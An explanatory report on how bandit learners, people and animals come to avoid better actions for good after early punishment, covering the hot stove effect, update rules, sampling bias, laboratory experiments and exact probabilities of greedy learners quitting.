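# How learning from punishment can make an AI system avoid an action for good: the multi-armed bandit account

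## What are a bandit problem, a punishment and a persistent avoidance?

A multi-armed bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choice. In each round, a learner picks one of several actions and receives a payoff that varies by chance. It does not know the average payoff of each action, and it sees a result only for the action it picked. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and describes a gambler choosing among several that look identical but pay out differently. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*, trace the model to work from the 1930s on clinical trials, in which a doctor has several treatments for one symptom, does not know how well any of them works, and must use earlier patients' outcomes to choose a treatment for the next. Companies now use bandit algorithms to decide which version of a web page to show. The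 model is also the simplest case of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards and penalties for its actions.

Such a learner can keep avoiding an action that is better than the one it chooses. If a good action happens to give low rewards the first few times, the learner switches to another. It only observes the results of actions it takes, so its low estimate of the better action is never corrected. The bandit model is simple enough to show exactly when this happens and how long it lasts, which makes it a useful starting point for asking whether trained AI systems can acquire the same fault.

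### One round, step by step

An example needs only two actions, one safe and one risky. The safe action always gives a reward of 0, and the learner knows this. The risky action gives +5 or −3 with equal probability, so its average reward is +1 and it is the better choice over many rounds. The learner knows neither the probabilities nor the average, so it keeps a current estimate of the risky action's average reward.

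At the start of each round, the learner compares that estimate with the safe action's value of 0 and picks one of the two actions. It sees the payoff and updates its estimate for only the action it took. A greedy learner always takes the action with the highest estimate. Exploration means taking an action that does not look best in order to learn about it, which a greedy learner never does on purpose.

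Under bandit feedback, a learner sees only the result of the action it chose. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) contrasts this with two richer kinds of feedback. An investor who buys one stock each morning has full feedback, because by evening they can see how every other stock moved too. A shop that makes a sale has partial feedback, because it can infer that the customer would also have bought at any lower price, which tells it about some of the prices it did not offer. The difference matters a great deal for avoidance. An investor who stops buying a stock still sees its results and will notice if the decision was wrong, whereas a news site that stops showing a headline gets no more evidence about how many clicks it would have had.

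### Two ways to update an estimate

The running average is the obvious rule: add up all the results of an action and divide by the number of times the learner took it. The constant-step rule moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result:

new estimate = old estimate + step × (result − old estimate)

The running average has the same form, except that its step shrinks with each result. The step is 1 for the first result, 1/2 for the second and 1/100 for the hundredth.

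Suppose the risky action yields +5, then −3, then −3. The constant-step learner has a step size of 0.2 and a starting estimate of 0. Both learners try the risky action in the first round.

| Round | Result | Running average | Constant-step estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | 5 | 0 + 0.2 × (5 − 0) = 1 |
| 2 | −3 | (5 − 3) / 2 = 1 | 1 + 0.2 × (−3 − 1) = 0.2 |
| 3 | −3 | (5 − 3 − 3) / 3 = −0.33 | 0.2 + 0.2 × (−3 − 0.2) = −0.44 |

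After rounds 1 and 2 both estimates are above 0, so a greedy learner stays with the risky action. After round 3 both are below 0, so from round 4 onwards it takes the safe action and receives 0. The estimate for the risky action never changes again, even though the action's true average is still +1. The learner would have corrected an overestimate by taking the action again, but it doesn't correct this underestimate because it no longer takes the action. Denrell and March (2001) call this tendency the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*.

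The two rules differ in how much weight they give to a long record. If a learner's estimate is 1 after a hundred tries, the running average takes 34 consecutive results of −3 to fall below 0, while the constant-step rule with a step of 0.2 takes only two. Designers accept this volatility because it lets the learner follow payoffs that drift over time. Ameloot (2016), in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, shows the drawback with a simulation in which a safe action always pays +1 and a risky one alternates between +5 for 800 tries and −10 for the next 800. With a constant step of 0.25, the estimate for the risky action follows the current block and never settles.

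A constant step does not by itself prevent lasting avoidance, because old results of an action fade only when new results of the same action come in. In Ameloot's simulation, the learner alternated between the two actions whatever it had learned, so new results kept coming. A greedy learner that has dropped the risky action stops updating its estimate of that action, and the two bad results that caused this keep their full weight for as long as it stays away.

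### Why punishment is relative

From here on, "punishment" means a result worse than the learner could have had from its alternative, whether that result is positive or negative. A payoff of 7 is a punishment if the safe action gives 10, but a payoff of −5 is not if the safe action gives −10.

If we add 10 to every payoff in the example, the safe action pays 10 and the risky one pays 15 or 7. The same run of luck now gives the risky action running averages of 15, 11 and 9.67. The average falls below the safe action's 10 in the same round in which it originally fell to −0.33, below the safe action's 0. Every average has risen by 10, so the comparisons between them come out as before. A greedy learner that has tried its actions and compares their averages therefore makes the same choices whether the bad outcomes are penalties or smaller rewards.

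This stops being true when the estimates start at a fixed number. The constant-step learner starts with an estimate of 0 for the risky action. If the safe action gives 10, the risky action looks worse before the learner has tried it, so a greedy learner never will. Subtracting 10 from the original payoffs means that the safe action gives −10 and the risky one −5 or −13. The same three draws then take the estimate from 0 to −1, −3.4 and −5.32. That is still well above −10, so the learner keeps choosing the risky action even though every payoff is now negative. It would take five more bad results in a row to make it stop.

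Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, extend the point to systems whose estimates come from a neural network. These estimates usually start near zero and represent the total of all future rewards, with each round's reward counting for a fraction γ of the previous round's. Adding a constant b to every reward raises every true value by b/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, a shift of 0.1 per round moves the true values by 10, while the network still starts near zero. An upward shift therefore makes untried actions look poor and the learner conservative, while a downward shift makes untried actions look attractive. In a grid maze where the only reward was +1 at the goal, Sun and colleagues found that a downward shift helped a standard learning method more than a bonus for rarely visited places did.

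Shifting rewards is equivalent to shifting starting estimates only if the learner's rule for choosing is unaffected by a constant added to every action's value, as the greedy rule is. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes this condition and credits the exact result, for learners with a table of values, to Wiewiora in 2003. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that in tasks with final states, adding a constant to every reward can also change which policy (the rule that gives each action its probability) is best. For instance, a bonus for every step makes it worthwhile to delay the end. This complication does not arise in the plain bandit, because the learner's choices do not affect how many rounds it gets.

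In large trained systems, shifting rewards by a constant may also harm learning in another way. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports an experiment on agents that defend a simulated computer network, trained with a method that adjusts action probabilities directly. The researchers subtracted five different constants, ranging from −0.5 to 1.5, from the same reward. The constant had a large effect on performance, mainly because a nonzero constant produced such large errors in the value estimates that a cap on the size of updates restricted learning. Whether the rewards were positive or negative mattered less. The theory for simple learners is therefore right that a constant can matter, but it is not enough to predict how a given training run will respond to one.

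### Permanent, vanishing and long avoidance

Avoidance is permanent if, after some round, the learner never takes the action again. The greedy learner in the table reaches this state by round 4. Avoidance is vanishing if the learner keeps returning to the action forever, but in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. It is merely long if the learner returns after a finite gap, however long, and the share does not shrink to zero.

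A good learner shows vanishing avoidance of a bad action. Kaufmann and Garivier review a theorem that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 about learners whose total loss grows more slowly than any power of the number of rounds, on every problem of a given class. Such a learner must keep testing a worse action, on average at least about ln(T)/d times in T rounds, where d measures how hard it is to tell the worse action's results from those of the best. If two treatments cure 60 and 50 per cent of patients, the learner must use the worse one roughly 450 times in 10,000 patients and 680 times in a million. These figures are only a guide, because the bound strictly applies only to very long runs, but the pattern is that the count keeps rising while the share falls, here from 4.5 per cent to less than a tenth of one per cent.

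A finite record of a learner's choices cannot show whether it has given up an action for good or only takes it rarely. Consider a learner that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the risky action in each round. There is a 37 per cent chance that it never does so in a thousand rounds, and its record would then look the same as that of a learner that has given up the action permanently. To call an avoidance permanent, one needs to know the learner's rule or have an argument about it.

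Avoidance, persistent or not, is mistaken if the avoided action's true average payoff is at least as high as that of the action the learner takes instead, and correct if it is lower. The learner in the table is mistaken even though it followed its results faithfully, because it gives up an average of +1 for a sure 0. In Ameloot's example, an action pays +5 half the time and −10 the other half, which averages −2.5. A learner that leaves it for a sure +1 is correct, even if it never tries that action again.

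Permanent avoidance can also be correct by design. Slivkins describes a rule for two actions with payoffs between 0 and 1. The learner alternates between them and puts a margin of √(2 ln T / n) around each action's average payoff, where T is the planned number of rounds and n is the number of times that action has been tried. When the whole range for one action lies below the whole range for the other, the learner permanently abandons the lower one. With 10,000 rounds planned and 200 tries of each action, the margin is about 0.30, so the averages must lie more than 0.6 apart. The chance of ever abandoning the better action is at most 2/T², which here is two in a hundred million. The greedy learner in the table also abandoned an action permanently, but after only three results.

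Ameloot's method, A-learning, is more abrupt than either. It keeps no estimates, and the learner flags an action the first time it brings an aversive signal, with "no second chance". Ameloot counts a learner as optimal if it eventually avoids such signals forever, and he argues that averages are an unreliable guide to that goal. A-learning succeeds on his +5/−10 example by this standard and also by average payoff. The two standards give different verdicts on the action that yields +5 or −3. If the −3 counts as an aversive signal, A-learning drops the action the first time it appears, which is a success by Ameloot's standard but a permanent mistake if the aim is the highest average payoff. In this report, "mistaken" means mistaken by average payoff, so anyone who wants some outcomes ruled out regardless of the average will judge some of the same cases differently.

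### What the model leaves out

In a bandit, the learner's actions don't affect the situation it faces next. Kaufmann and Garivier describe the bandit as a decision process with a single state, whereas general reinforcement learning has many. With many states, an action's harm can come later. Ameloot describes zones where nothing aversive happens immediately but where the learner cannot reliably escape later aversive signals, so it has to steer away long before the harm arrives. The learner may then come to avoid harmless early steps. This may also cut it off from everything beyond them, which is a larger loss than one action in a bandit.

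The plain model also keeps a separate estimate for each action, whereas most real learners generalise. Ameloot's learner sees only yes-or-no features of a state, and it attaches its flags to pairs of a feature and an action. A punishment in one state can therefore remove an action in another state where the learner has never tried it, unless some other feature present there still proposes the action. Generalisation can also help an abandoned action recover. Slivkins covers models in which payoffs have a known structure, such as a straight-line relation to some measurable property of the actions. Trying one action then gives evidence about similar ones, so the estimate for an abandoned action can rise again without the learner retrying it. Depending on what the learner treats as alike, generalisation can make avoidance spread much further than the two-action example suggests, or end much sooner.

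## Why do mistaken low estimates last longer than mistaken high ones?

Suppose two greedy learners each try the +5/−3 action once. One gets +5 and the other gets −3. The true average is +1, so one estimate is 4 too high and the other is 4 too low. The lucky learner takes the action again, and new results lower its estimate. After five more good results and five bad ones, the estimate is 1.36, provided no run of bad results has made the learner stop before then. The unlucky learner switches to the safe action, so its estimate stays at −3.

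A mistaken estimate both lasts and does harm only when it is low enough to make the learner switch away from a good action. An estimate of 0.2 is also too low, but it is still above the safe action's value of 0, so the learner keeps taking the action and corrects the estimate. High estimates can last too. If an action truly averages −5 and the learner estimates −1, the learner avoids the action and never corrects the estimate, but this does no harm because avoiding the action is right.

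The name "hot stove effect" comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has been on a hot stove will never get on a hot stove again, nor on a cold one. Denrell and March used the effect to explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. They argued that this apparent dislike can come from learning rather than temperament, because a learner that repeats whatever has succeeded tends to avoid risky or new actions. They found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning weakens the bias, but also makes the learner stay longer with actions that really are poor.

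### When the learner only cuts back

Mistaken low estimates can last longer than mistaken high ones even when the learner doesn't drop an action completely. An animal that prefers one plant still comes across others while it searches, and a firm that prefers one university's graduates hires a few from elsewhere when it runs short. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) shows that taking fewer samples after a bad start is enough to produce this bias.

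In the first period of his example, the learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and averages them. In the second period, it draws ten more payoffs if that average is positive and only one more if not. It then averages all the payoffs with equal weight. The expected final average is −0.141, although the true mean is 0.

New draws have an expected value of 0, so they tend to move a first average of +1 or −1 towards the true value, but ten draws tend to move it much further than one.

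| | First average +1 | First average −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two payoffs | 2 | −2 |
| Further draws | 10 | 1 |
| Expected final average | 2/12 = 0.17 | −2/3 = −0.67 |

The good start shrinks by five-sixths and the bad start by only a third. The same fractions apply to the whole population of learners. Half of them have a first average above zero. The mean of those first averages is 0.564, which shrinks to 0.094. For the other half, the mean is −0.564, which shrinks only to −0.376. The mean across all learners is then −0.141.

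Most learners also finish with an average below zero. Denrell reports 58.7 per cent, and an exact calculation gives 58.5. About 37 per cent of the learners who start above zero finish below it, while only 20 per cent of those who start below zero finish above it. If the learner took no further draws after a bad start, the expected average would be −0.235 and 68 per cent would finish below zero.

Denrell's general formula for this case, with k first draws, h further draws if their average exceeds a threshold c and l further draws otherwise, is

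expected error = −σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × e^(−c²k/2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. With the threshold at 0, the error grows in proportion to σ: a standard deviation of 5 gives −0.705. This is why the effect works against risky actions in particular. The last factor shows that the error is largest when the threshold equals the action's true mean. If the threshold represents what the alternative pays, the bias is strongest when the two actions are almost equally good. In the example, moving the threshold one standard deviation away from the true mean, in either direction, cuts the error from −0.141 to −0.052.

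### How general is the bias?

The result does not depend on the normal distribution. Denrell proves that whenever a better first average leads to more further draws, the expected final average is below the true mean, whatever the distribution of payoffs. The proof splits the final average into the first-period average, with weight w = k/(k + further draws), and the later payoffs, whose expected value is the true mean. The expected final average then equals

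true mean + covariance of the first average and w

If good early results lead to more draws, they get less weight in the final average, so the covariance between early results and their weight is negative. The sign reverses if bad early results lead to more draws, so an inspector who runs extra tests on machines that did badly at first, and averages all the results, will overrate machines on average. Denrell also proves that when payoffs have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, more than half of the learners finish with an average that is too low.

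The constant-step rule has the same bias as the running average, provided the learner's starting estimate is correct. With a step of 0.2, the earlier estimate has 80 per cent of the weight after one more result and 11 per cent after ten.

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a probability distribution over what the action's true average might be, and revises it by the rules of probability. Because it accounts for how few results it has, one or two bad ones lower its estimate only a little. Denrell shows that the average estimate across many such learners equals the average of the prior, so it isn't lowered by each learner sampling less after a bad start. This follows because a learner that could predict which way its next results would move its estimate should already have adjusted it.

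Yet if the prior and the payoffs are both normal, most of these learners end up with a belief below the prior's average. In one of Denrell's examples, the true averages vary across learners with mean 0 and variance 1, the payoffs also have variance 1, and the sampling rule is the same as before. After both periods, 53.4 per cent of learners believe that their action's average is negative, although they all know that only half of the true averages are negative. Low beliefs stay closer to 0 than high beliefs do because they rest on fewer draws. The many slightly low beliefs therefore balance a smaller number of clearly high ones.

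This theorem shows that most learners can end up with estimates below the prior's average even when they all use their evidence correctly. It doesn't show that 53.4 per cent of the learners are wrong, because it compares each estimate with the prior's average, not with the true average of that learner's own action. When learners choose by whether their estimate is above or below zero, which side most estimates fall on matters more than the average estimate.

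### Which estimates in a bandit are too low, and which too high?

Denrell's learner has one action and two periods. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, cover any number of actions and rounds. They consider rules under which a higher result for an action, with everything else unchanged, never leads the learner to take that action less often. The greedy rule meets this condition. So do common versions of two popular exploration methods: upper confidence bound (UCB) rules, which add a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate, and Thompson sampling, which takes each action with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far. Under all of these, the running average of any given action at a round fixed in advance is, in expectation, at or below the truth. The size of the error is

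expected error = −covariance(average, number of tries) / expected number of tries

This formula holds because the expected total payoff from an action equals its true mean times the expected number of tries. In Denrell's example, learners with a good start finish with an expected total of +1.13 from 12 draws, and those with a bad start finish with −1.13 from 3 draws. The totals cancel, so someone who pooled the payoffs of many learners and divided by all their draws would get the right answer of 0. Averaging the learners' separate estimates gives a number below 0, because the unlucky learners divide their total by fewer draws.

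Shin and colleagues used simulations to check whether a learner's average for each action comes out too high or too low. The three actions had true means of 1, 2 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Each action was tried once, and then a learning rule chose until round 200. Over 10,000 repetitions, the average for every action came out too low under the greedy rule, UCB and Thompson sampling. Exploration therefore does not remove the bias, but it does give the learner more chances to correct the averages.

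The bias can become positive if the results also determine when the experiment stops or which action is reported. Suppose an action pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the experimenter stops at the first 1. The expected value of the observed average is then 0.69, not 0.5. Picking the action with the best record has a similar effect, because a lucky action is more likely to be picked. Shin and colleagues prove that for lil'UCB, an algorithm that searches for the best action, the observed average of the action it reports is always too high in expectation. An engineer who relies on the record of the action a learner settled on may therefore overestimate that action, even though each action's average, taken over many runs, is too low.

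### Do people take more risk when they can see what they missed?

Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) uses this mechanism to explain risk taking. A learner with no dislike of risk chooses between a sure payoff and a gamble with the same average and a symmetric distribution. It may come to prefer the sure payoff, even if it follows an optimal learning policy. The theory also predicts that people will take more risks if they can see forgone payoffs, the results of the action they did not choose, because a bad run then no longer stops them from learning about the gamble. Experimenters can test this by showing forgone payoffs to one group and hiding them from another.

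*Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez, 2022) reports the experiment that most closely matches the theory's conditions. In it, 525 people recruited online each chose 100 times between two unlabelled buttons. One button always gave 250 points and the other gave 500 or 0. In the version where the chance of 500 stayed at one half, the two buttons had the same average. People who saw only the result of the button they chose picked the risky button 38 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for people who saw both results. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and people who saw both results still preferred the sure payoff.

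Another version of the experiment suggests a second cause of lasting avoidance. The risky button's chance of paying 500 points began at 1 per cent and rose by one percentage point per round, so the button became the better choice after round 50. People were slow to return to it even when they saw what it would have paid every time, so hidden results cannot explain the delay. Konstantinidis and colleagues analysed the choices with models of memory and learning and found that people who relied more on recent results adapted better. Giving too much weight to old evidence can therefore keep a person avoiding an action that has improved, even when they have new evidence.

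Earlier experiments had also found that showing people forgone payoffs had weak effects. *The effect of foregone payoffs on underweighting small probability events* (Yechiam and Busemeyer, 2006) describes one by Haruvy and Erev, in which people chose 200 times between a sure 10 and an equal chance of 1 or 21. Showing forgone payoffs made a difference of about five percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In another, by Grosskopf and colleagues, people chose among 100 buttons, half of them riskier and slightly worse on average. Forgone payoffs raised the share of risky choices from 41 to 53 per cent in the first 100 rounds, but in the second half of the task both groups made risky choices about 50 per cent of the time.

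Yechiam and Busemeyer got a longer-lasting effect by making the bad outcome rare. Eighty students each chose 400 times between two buttons that always lost money. The safe button usually lost 2 cents. The risky one usually lost 1 cent, but for some students it lost 300 cents one time in 200, and for the others it lost 30 cents one time in 20. Half of the students also saw, in every second round, the result of the button they had not pressed. Among students without this information, risky choices fell from 65 per cent in the first 50 rounds to 40 per cent in the last 50, compared with a fall from 67 to 64 per cent among those who had it.

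That pattern fits the hot stove effect, but the students who moved away from the risky button were not mistaken, since it lost about 2.5 cents a round on average and the safe one about 2. In the version with the 300-cent loss, students who saw forgone payoffs lost $9.58 on average, compared with $9.04 for those who did not. They took more risks even though they had seen the 300-cent loss more often. Yechiam and Busemeyer attribute this to the influence of the most frequent outcome: in nearly every round, these students saw that the risky button lost a cent less than the safe one. Some students also showed a gambler's fallacy, choosing the risky button more often after seeing a large loss, as if another were now less likely.

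### Fujikawa's test of two explanations

People who learn from experience often behave as if they rely on only a few past results, and a small sample will usually miss a rare outcome. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, tried to separate this habit from the hot stove effect. In the key problem, people choose between a sure 3 points and a gamble that gives 4 points 80 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.2. Someone who relies on small samples will mostly remember 4s and choose the gamble, while someone subject to the hot stove effect will abandon it after a zero or two and take the sure 3.

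In earlier experiments by Barron and Erev, 48 people chose the gamble 63 per cent of the time, which suggested that reliance on small samples was stronger than the hot stove effect. Fujikawa gave the same problem to 42 students in Kyoto, who made 400 choices and saw only the results of the options they chose. They chose the gamble 48 per cent of the time. He concluded that the two effects are about equally important and roughly cancel out in this problem.

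In a further problem, both explanations predict the same mistake. The choice was between a sure 3 and a 10 per cent chance of 32, which again averages 3.2. Fujikawa's students chose the gamble, the better action, 22 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent in the earlier work. Seventeen of the 42 chose it ten times or fewer in 400 rounds. Someone who tries it ten times has a 35 per cent chance of never seeing the 32, so some of these students may have had no reason to think the button ever paid anything.

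Students differed widely in the first problem, which its average doesn't show. Nine took the gamble in fewer than a tenth of the rounds, and five took it in more than nine-tenths. Three took it exactly once. We would expect this split if early luck decided who kept taking the gamble and who stopped, but it could also arise if students simply differed in their taste for risk. Fujikawa's table gives each person's share of choices but not the results that came before them, so we can't use it to distinguish these explanations.

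A larger weakness is that the 63 and 48 per cent in Fujikawa's main comparison come from different groups of people in different laboratories, and he had no group that saw forgone payoffs. The gap could reflect differences in the participants or the payment as easily as the strength of the hot stove effect. His study shows that reliance on small samples isn't always the stronger effect, but it is weak evidence about how much of the avoidance comes from missing feedback.

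### Learning traps without bad luck

So far, the learner has needed an unlucky draw to go wrong, but Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, produced lasting avoidance in a task where every option had a fixed payoff. They told 101 online participants to collect honey from hives of cartoon bees. The bees differed in four features, such as striped or spotted bodies and single or double wings. Only two features mattered, and one combination of those two was dangerous, so a quarter of the 16 varieties were dangerous. Harvesting a friendly hive earned 2 cents, harvesting a dangerous one lost 10 cents, and leaving a hive alone earned nothing.

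The trap comes from attending to too few features. Suppose that striped bees with double wings are dangerous and all others are friendly. A participant who gets stung may notice only the stripes. Half of the striped varieties are friendly, but harvesting striped bees indiscriminately loses 4 cents on average, so a participant who can't tell them apart is right to avoid them all. That participant then misses a third of the friendly varieties, along with the experiences that would show that the wings matter.

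One group learned what was in a hive only by harvesting it, while the other also found out about the hives it avoided. After 64 learning rounds, everyone took a test without feedback. The first group chose correctly 71.5 per cent of the time, against 81.5 per cent for the group with full information. The first group's choices also fitted a rule based on a single feature more closely. On average, it estimated that 36 per cent of hives were dangerous, and the group with full information estimated 28 per cent. The true figure was 25 per cent. The difference between the two estimates fell just short of statistical significance. The groups did not differ significantly in the money they earned, partly because a few people with full information harvested almost everything.

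Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a standard model of how people learn categories. The model fell into the trap when it got feedback only on the hives it approached, but escaped when it got the same amount of feedback on hives picked at random. The trap therefore comes from a lack of evidence about the hives that could correct the rule, rather than a lack of evidence in general. Turning off the model's tendency to concentrate on a few features also removed the lasting bias, although that tendency helped the model learn faster when it had full information.

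This trap seems easier to produce than the simple version. Rich and Gureckis remark that the hot stove effect with a single risky option has been surprisingly hard to create in the laboratory, which fits the small differences in the experiments on forgone payoffs. People in such tasks often explore. Even in the bee experiment, the group without full information began by harvesting more hives than the other group. In *The limits of learning* (2018), Rich and Gureckis found that people still reliably fell into the feature trap when the experimenters made changes that should have helped them avoid it. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports, however, that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap and learned the task's true structure better.

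### Avoidance in animals

Animals face the same problem with food. An animal that falls ill after eating something may avoid it from then on, and so never learn whether the food is usually safe. Yechiam and Busemeyer summarise several studies in which an animal lost the aversion after fewer feeding sessions if it could see others eating similar food. Watching them gave the animal information it missed by avoiding the food, much as forgone payoffs do in the laboratory. Companions can also strengthen an aversion, as when rats that already avoided a substance avoided it more after smelling it on a dead rat.

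These studies show that information from others can change an aversion, but they don't show that the animals were wrong to have it. Avoiding a food that might be poisonous can be worthwhile even if the animal misses some good meals. There is a stronger case for calling avoidance a mistake when the animal's surroundings have changed. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, a review of how animals cope with rapid changes made by humans, treats avoiding beneficial options as one of two main errors that learning may fail to correct. The mechanisms it lists include sampling that depends on past results and generalisation from one thing to another.

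Watching others helps only if some of them still take the avoided action. Denrell points to online reviews, where this condition can fail. If customers avoid poorly rated products and only buyers write reviews, a few bad early ratings will last longer than a few good ones, because a product nobody buys gets no new reviews, even though every customer can see the existing ones.

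## How often does a learner that never explores abandon a good action for good?

A greedy learner with one risky and one safe action permanently drops the risky one the first time its estimate of the risky action's payoff falls below the safe payoff. In simple cases, we can calculate exactly how likely this is.

### The gambler's ruin

Suppose the risky action pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, so it averages +0.2, and the safe action pays 0. The learner stays with the risky action as long as the action's average payoff so far is 0 or more. That average is negative exactly when the total payoff is, so the learner quits the first time the total reaches −1.

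Let r be the probability that the total ever falls one point below its present level. A loss on the next try does this at once. A win puts the total one point higher, so it then has to fall by one point twice, which has probability r². Therefore

r = 0.4 + 0.6r²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. If r were 1, the total would be certain to fall to every lower level, but a total that gains 0.2 per try on average rises without limit in the long run. So r is 2/3, the ratio 0.4/0.6. Mathematicians call this calculation the gambler's ruin, after a gambler who bets until the money runs out.

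Two-thirds of these learners therefore abandon the better action forever. Most of them do so early. Forty per cent of all learners quit after the first try, and 57 per cent have quit by the seventh. If learners also leave whenever their average is exactly 0 after a try, 80 per cent quit.

A learner's regret is the reward it misses by not always taking the best action. Each learner that abandons the good action misses 0.2 per round, so the average regret across all learners grows by about 0.13 per round. A good learner's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

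### Optimistic starting values

A favourable starting record makes the learner less likely to quit, just as a larger purse makes a gambler less likely to go broke. If the learner starts with a total of 5, as though it had already won five times, it quits only if the total falls by six points, which has a probability of (2/3)⁶, or about 9 per cent. Each extra point at the start multiplies the risk by 2/3, so a starting total of 11 brings it below 1 per cent, but no finite total brings it to zero.

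Optimism makes a learner slower to quit a bad action. A learner that starts at 5 and faces an action that wins only 40 per cent of the time is certain to quit, but first it loses six points over an average of 30 tries, compared with one point over 5 tries for a learner that starts at 0. The extra loss is small if thousands of rounds remain.

To lower the probability of quitting, the optimistic starting estimate must also count as a number of earlier tries. Under the plain running average, the first real result completely replaces the starting estimate, so a high one makes the learner try the action once but leaves the probability of quitting at 2/3.

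### Rare, severe punishment

Suppose the risky action instead pays +1 with probability 0.95 and −10 otherwise. Its average is 0.45, more than twice as high as before. But a loss within the first ten tries always makes the learner quit, because the learner has won at most nine points by then. The probability of such a loss is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and some of the remaining learners quit later.

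We can find the exact figure for any action that pays +1 with probability p and otherwise, with probability q, loses a whole number of points L. Let s(n) be the probability that a learner with total n never quits. Then

s(n) = p × s(n + 1) + q × s(n − L)

where s is 0 for negative totals. If we add up these equations for every total from 0 to some very large number, nearly all the terms cancel. The terms left over at the top are close to 1, because a learner with a huge total almost never quits. This leaves p × s(0) = p − qL, and so

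probability of quitting = qL/p

This is the action's expected loss per try divided by its expected win per try. It gives 2/3 for the first example, as it should, and 0.5/0.95, or 53 per cent, for the second. The table compares these two actions with a third that has the same average as the second but only mild losses.

| Risky action | Average | Quits, starting at 0 | Quits, starting at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
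| +1 (60%) or −1 (40%) | 0.20 | 67% | 9% |
| +1 (72.5%) or −1 (27.5%) | 0.45 | 38% | 0.3% |
| +1 (95%) or −10 (5%) | 0.45 | 53% | 39% |

With the average held at 0.45, making the punishment rare and severe raises the share of learners who quit from 38 to 53 per cent. It also makes the optimistic start much less useful, because a single loss can cancel a five-point lead. The learner would need to start with about 18 points to reduce its risk of quitting to 9 per cent.

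### A constant step makes quitting certain

A learner that uses a running average becomes steadily less likely to abandon a good action if it keeps choosing it through the early rounds, but a constant step removes this protection. Suppose a learner in the first example uses a step of 0.1. Its estimate can never exceed 1, the best possible result, and even from 1, seven losses in a row bring it down to −1 + 2 × 0.9⁷, or about −0.04, and the learner quits.

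The probability that any given seven tries are all losses is 0.4⁷, or about 1 in 610. A learner that kept taking the action would be certain to have such a run eventually, after about 1,000 tries on average. So all of these learners quit, whereas a third of those with a running average stay forever. Most quit long before a run of seven losses. If the starting estimate is 0, one loss lowers it to −0.1, and a win followed by a loss leaves it at −0.01, so 64 per cent of learners have quit after two tries.

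The same argument applies to any greedy learner with a constant step and a safe alternative, as long as payoffs have an upper limit and the risky action sometimes pays less than the safe one. A better risky action only delays quitting. If it won 90 per cent of the time, a run of seven losses would take about 11 million tries on average, although the learner might quit sooner after a different sequence of wins and losses. A smaller step also delays quitting. With a step of 0.01, it takes 69 straight losses to bring the estimate from 1 to below 0. The effect of an optimistic starting estimate fades too. With a step of 0.1, a starting estimate of 5 adds only 0.03 to the current estimate after 50 tries.

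### When both actions are uncertain

So far the alternative has been a safe action with a known payoff. If the learner is uncertain about both actions, it can return to the one it dropped when the other pays less than expected. It then abandons the better action for good only if, by chance, that action looks bad early on and the worse one keeps looking good enough that the learner never switches back.

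Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, give a simple example. Two actions give a reward of 1 or 0, with averages of 0.9 and 0.1, and the learner tries each once. There is a 1 per cent chance that the better action gives 0 and the worse one gives 1. The better action's observed average then stays at 0, while the worse one's can shrink but never reach 0, so the learner never goes back. This failure is rare here, but when it happens the learner loses an average of 0.8 in reward per round for as long as it runs.

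This argument becomes very weak if the learner starts with more data, because every early result of the better action would have to be 0. If that action gives a reward of 1 half the time, the chance of 20 zeros is about one in a million. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bandit Social Learning* that the actual chance of abandoning the better action is far greater. They describe their results as the first general results on the failure of greedy choice in bandits.

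Their setting is close to the online reviews that Denrell discussed. Customers arrive one at a time, read every earlier review of two products, buy the one that looks better and leave a review. Each product satisfies a customer with a fixed, unknown probability and starts with N₀ reviews. Because each customer sees all the earlier reviews and cares only about their own purchase, together they behave like one greedy learner. Learning fails completely if no customer ever buys the better product.

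When the gap between the two products is smaller than about 1/√N₀, the probability of this failure is at least a constant times 1/√N₀. Quadrupling the number of initial reviews therefore only halves this minimum. The theorem does not specify the constant, which depends on how far the two averages are from 0 and 1, so the size of the minimum is unknown.

For larger gaps, the bound has an extra factor that shrinks exponentially with N₀ times the square of the gap. If the products differ by 0.1, N₀ times the squared gap is 1 with 100 initial reviews of each product and 100 with 10,000 reviews of each. Enough early evidence therefore protects a greedy learner, but the amount required grows quickly as the actions become more alike.

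### Why the risk falls so slowly

The proof combines the two pieces of luck. Banihashem and colleagues set two thresholds slightly below the worse product's true average, one a little lower than the other. If the better product's average over its N₀ initial reviews falls below the lower threshold, and the worse product's average never drops below the upper one, then the learning fails and nobody ever buys the better product.

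An average of N₀ results typically differs from the true value by about 1/√N₀. If the gap is no larger than that, the better product has a reasonable chance of starting below the lower threshold, however large N₀ is.

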